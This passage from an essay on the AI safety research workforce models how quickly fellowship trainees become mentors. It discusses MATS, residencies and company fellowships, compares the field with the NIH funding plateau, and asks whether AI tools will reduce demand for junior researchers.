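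The best reply to these critics is that an employer usually has a second choice for a job, whereas an organisation may never exist without its founder. This is a good reason to value founders who have an original plan and an experienced partner, but a weaker reason to train more juniors in the hope that some become founders.

### How quickly can trainees become mentors?

New organisations still need people who can supervise. Training eventually produces supervisors, but a graduate who starts a job this year will not be ready to direct other people's research for some time.

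Suppose each mentor trains three people a year, one in ten of those becomes a mentor four years later, and no mentor ever leaves. If M is the number of mentors in year t,

M(t) = M(t − 1) + 0.3 × M(t − 4)

Once growth settles to a constant rate, each year's number of mentors is g times the last, so g⁴ = g³ + 0.3. The solution is g = 1.18, so the number of mentors grows by 18% a year. If trainees could mentor after one year, the equation would be g = 1 + 0.3, and the number would grow by 30% a year. After eight years at these steady rates, 100 mentors would become about 380 with the four-year delay and about 820 with the one-year delay.

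| Delay before mentoring | 1 in 20 becomes a mentor | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% a year | 30% | 60% |
| 2 years | 13% | 24% | 42% |
| 4 years | 11% | 18% | 28% |

With a four-year delay, doubling the share who become mentors helps almost as much as cutting the delay to one year. It may also be more realistic, since a program could select and train people to supervise but can't do much to help them gain experience faster. If 10% of mentors stop mentoring each year, the growth rate in the main example drops from 18% to about 12%.

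Fellowship places have grown faster than this. MATS filled 123 places in its Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24 rounds and planned 240 for the winter and summer of 2026, an increase of 25% a year. A full-sized autumn round would raise that rate to 43%. If places grow by 25% a year and mentors by 18%, a mentor who now trains three people a year will have to train about four in five years, or nearly eight if places grow by 43%.

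MATS has avoided this problem so far, since its number of mentors grew from 15 to 100 between the summers of 2023 and 2026. Some of its trainees return as mentors, including Hobbhahn, but three years is too short for them to account for most of that growth. The number could grow faster than in the model because many experienced researchers had never mentored, and because MATS began to count co-mentors. This can continue only until most of the willing researchers have signed up, after which growth depends on how many new researchers the field produces or attracts.

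### What programs are doing to add capacity

By itself, MATS's third yearly round makes the job shortage worse, because adding a round of the usual size means 50% more people leave MATS to look for work each year. MATS describes the change as a way to expand capacity for research as well as training, and participants do produce research during the program.

The founding track, which starts with that round, is meant to address the job shortage. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* says that organisations increasingly lack people who can manage and expand them, promising ideas outnumber the general managers who could take them on, and money is arriving faster than anyone can use it. Participants spend the program building a new project with weekly guidance from founders, chief executives and program directors.

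One mentor, who works from BlueDot's office, offers at least two half-hour meetings a week and expects participants to choose a project within two weeks. Halcyon, which backs new AI safety organisations, schedules 45 minutes every other week. Neither arrangement uses much research supervision. Some mentors also look for people from outside the field, such as early employees of a successful start-up or consultants with five years' experience, who could fill management jobs that a junior researcher couldn't.

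It is too early to say whether these projects will employ anyone. New organisations often start very small. For example, Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organisations, has featured Wiser Human among its start-ups, and Wiser Human lists two co-founders. One trained researcher who joins such an organisation may need as much of the founders' time as all their other work.

MATS has also launched a residency for experienced researchers, with up to 30 places a year, each lasting six to 24 months. Its Bridge track brings in academics and industry researchers from neighbouring fields, its Anchor track offers a two-year staff post, and its Incubation track supports people starting an organisation or research agenda. Bridge looks most useful for easing the shortage of supervisors, because a machine learning professor already knows how to run a research group and mainly needs to learn about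 AI safety. Timaeus planned something similar for tenured faculty, who would keep their university jobs.

If ten residents a year each went on to supervise two juniors, the residency would add 20 supervised places a year without the four-year wait. These numbers are invented, and MATS presents the residency as a way to work independently and doesn't require residents to supervise anyone. Bridge is also open to MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company, and those residents use up support while they wait for a job.

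Company fellowships connect training to hiring more closely. If all of Anthropic's 200 or more fellows had finished, its hiring rate of over 35% would mean it hired at least 70 of them. Anthropic already knows the fellows' work when it hires them, and it pays for both the fellowship and the job.

This is good evidence that a company can absorb people it trains, but not that the fellowship created 70 jobs, since Anthropic might have hired other people for some of them without it. The fellows it doesn't hire also compete with MATS alumni for places elsewhere.

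### What happened when the NIH budget stopped growing

The clearest warning about this kind of growth comes from American biomedical research. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, then held it nearly level for several years while inflation reduced its value. During the doubling, universities built laboratories and took on more graduate students and postdocs, but permanent faculty posts grew much more slowly. NIH funded about 30% of research grant applications in 2003 but only about 20% in 2006, because many more scientists were applying. Many young scientists stayed in temporary posts longer, as the earlier comparison of postdocs in different fields also suggested.

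A funding plateau sharply reduces hiring because hiring depends on how fast a field is growing as well as on its size. Suppose a field employs 1,000 people, grows by 25% a year and loses 5% of its staff annually. It hires 300 people a year, 250 for new posts and 50 as replacements. If funding stays level instead, it hires only 50, a fall of 83%, even though nobody has cut its budget. Programs that had been training enough people to fill 300 posts would then have six graduates for each vacancy.

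AI safety could adjust more easily than biomedicine did. A fellowship lasts months, so a program can shrink its next round, while a second-year doctoral student in 2003 was several years from finishing. Biomedical laboratory heads also relied on students and postdocs to do their grant-funded research, so they had a reason to keep recruiting even when job prospects were poor. Mentors at MATS gain less from each participant and can stop after one round. People with machine learning skills can also find well-paid work elsewhere.

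AI safety is more exposed in other ways, because Coefficient Giving pays for much of the training and for many of the nonprofit jobs that follow, so one change in its plans could reduce both. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving will initially be Resolution's only funder. Resolution intends to raise money from others once it can show results. AI companies use other money to hire, so they might keep hiring if donations fell, but they could stop for reasons unrelated to how many people need jobs.

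### Will AI do the work that juniors are trained for?

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to run experiments and write code. According to MATS, they also found that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from a model, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

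By spring 2026, Timaeus was describing this as its normal way of working. Its AI assistants did calculations, ran experiments and wrote code, and the main limit on its research had become checking their work and deciding what they should do next. It compared the job to supervising graduate students and preferred applicants who had done that, which few people straight out of a fellowship have.

Resolution wants to partly automate alignment research, and it argues that the best AI systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress". It has a stake in this claim because much of its plan depends on it. But *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, written by theorists who are joining Resolution and hope to use AI to speed up their research, says it isn't clear how much AI will help.

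AI tools could also create junior jobs by reducing the time supervision takes. In the earlier example, a senior researcher had four hours a week for new colleagues and a recent graduate needed all four. If the graduate could get routine help from an AI model and needed only two hours, the senior researcher could supervise two graduates. But the senior researcher could also spend the four hours directing AI agents and hire nobody. The choice depends on whether a graduate can save the senior researcher time by doing something the agents can't, such as reliably finding errors in an agent's experiment rather than only running it.

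Employers were still hiring in 2026. Timaeus advertised for an engineer and three research scientists, and it wanted one kind of scientist to contribute mainly by "iterating fast on experiments". Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes plans to expand its San Francisco office from three people to at least ten by the end of the year and to open another in Washington. Apollo also said its monitoring research was held back mainly by the need for "more hands on deck". These vacancies show that AI had not yet removed the need for more staff, but they don't show how many of the jobs a fellowship graduate could get.

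Someone who starts MATS in January 2027, spends 12 weeks there and stays for a year-long extension will look for a job in spring 2028, during the period when employers expected to need fewer juniors. If they then need four years of experience to become a mentor, they will start mentoring in 2032. Programs can prepare for the lower demand for juniors by having participants check and direct the work of AI agents during the fellowship. But if employers stop hiring juniors altogether, the field will also lose the jobs in which people learn to supervise, and the number of mentors will grow more slowly than 18% a year.
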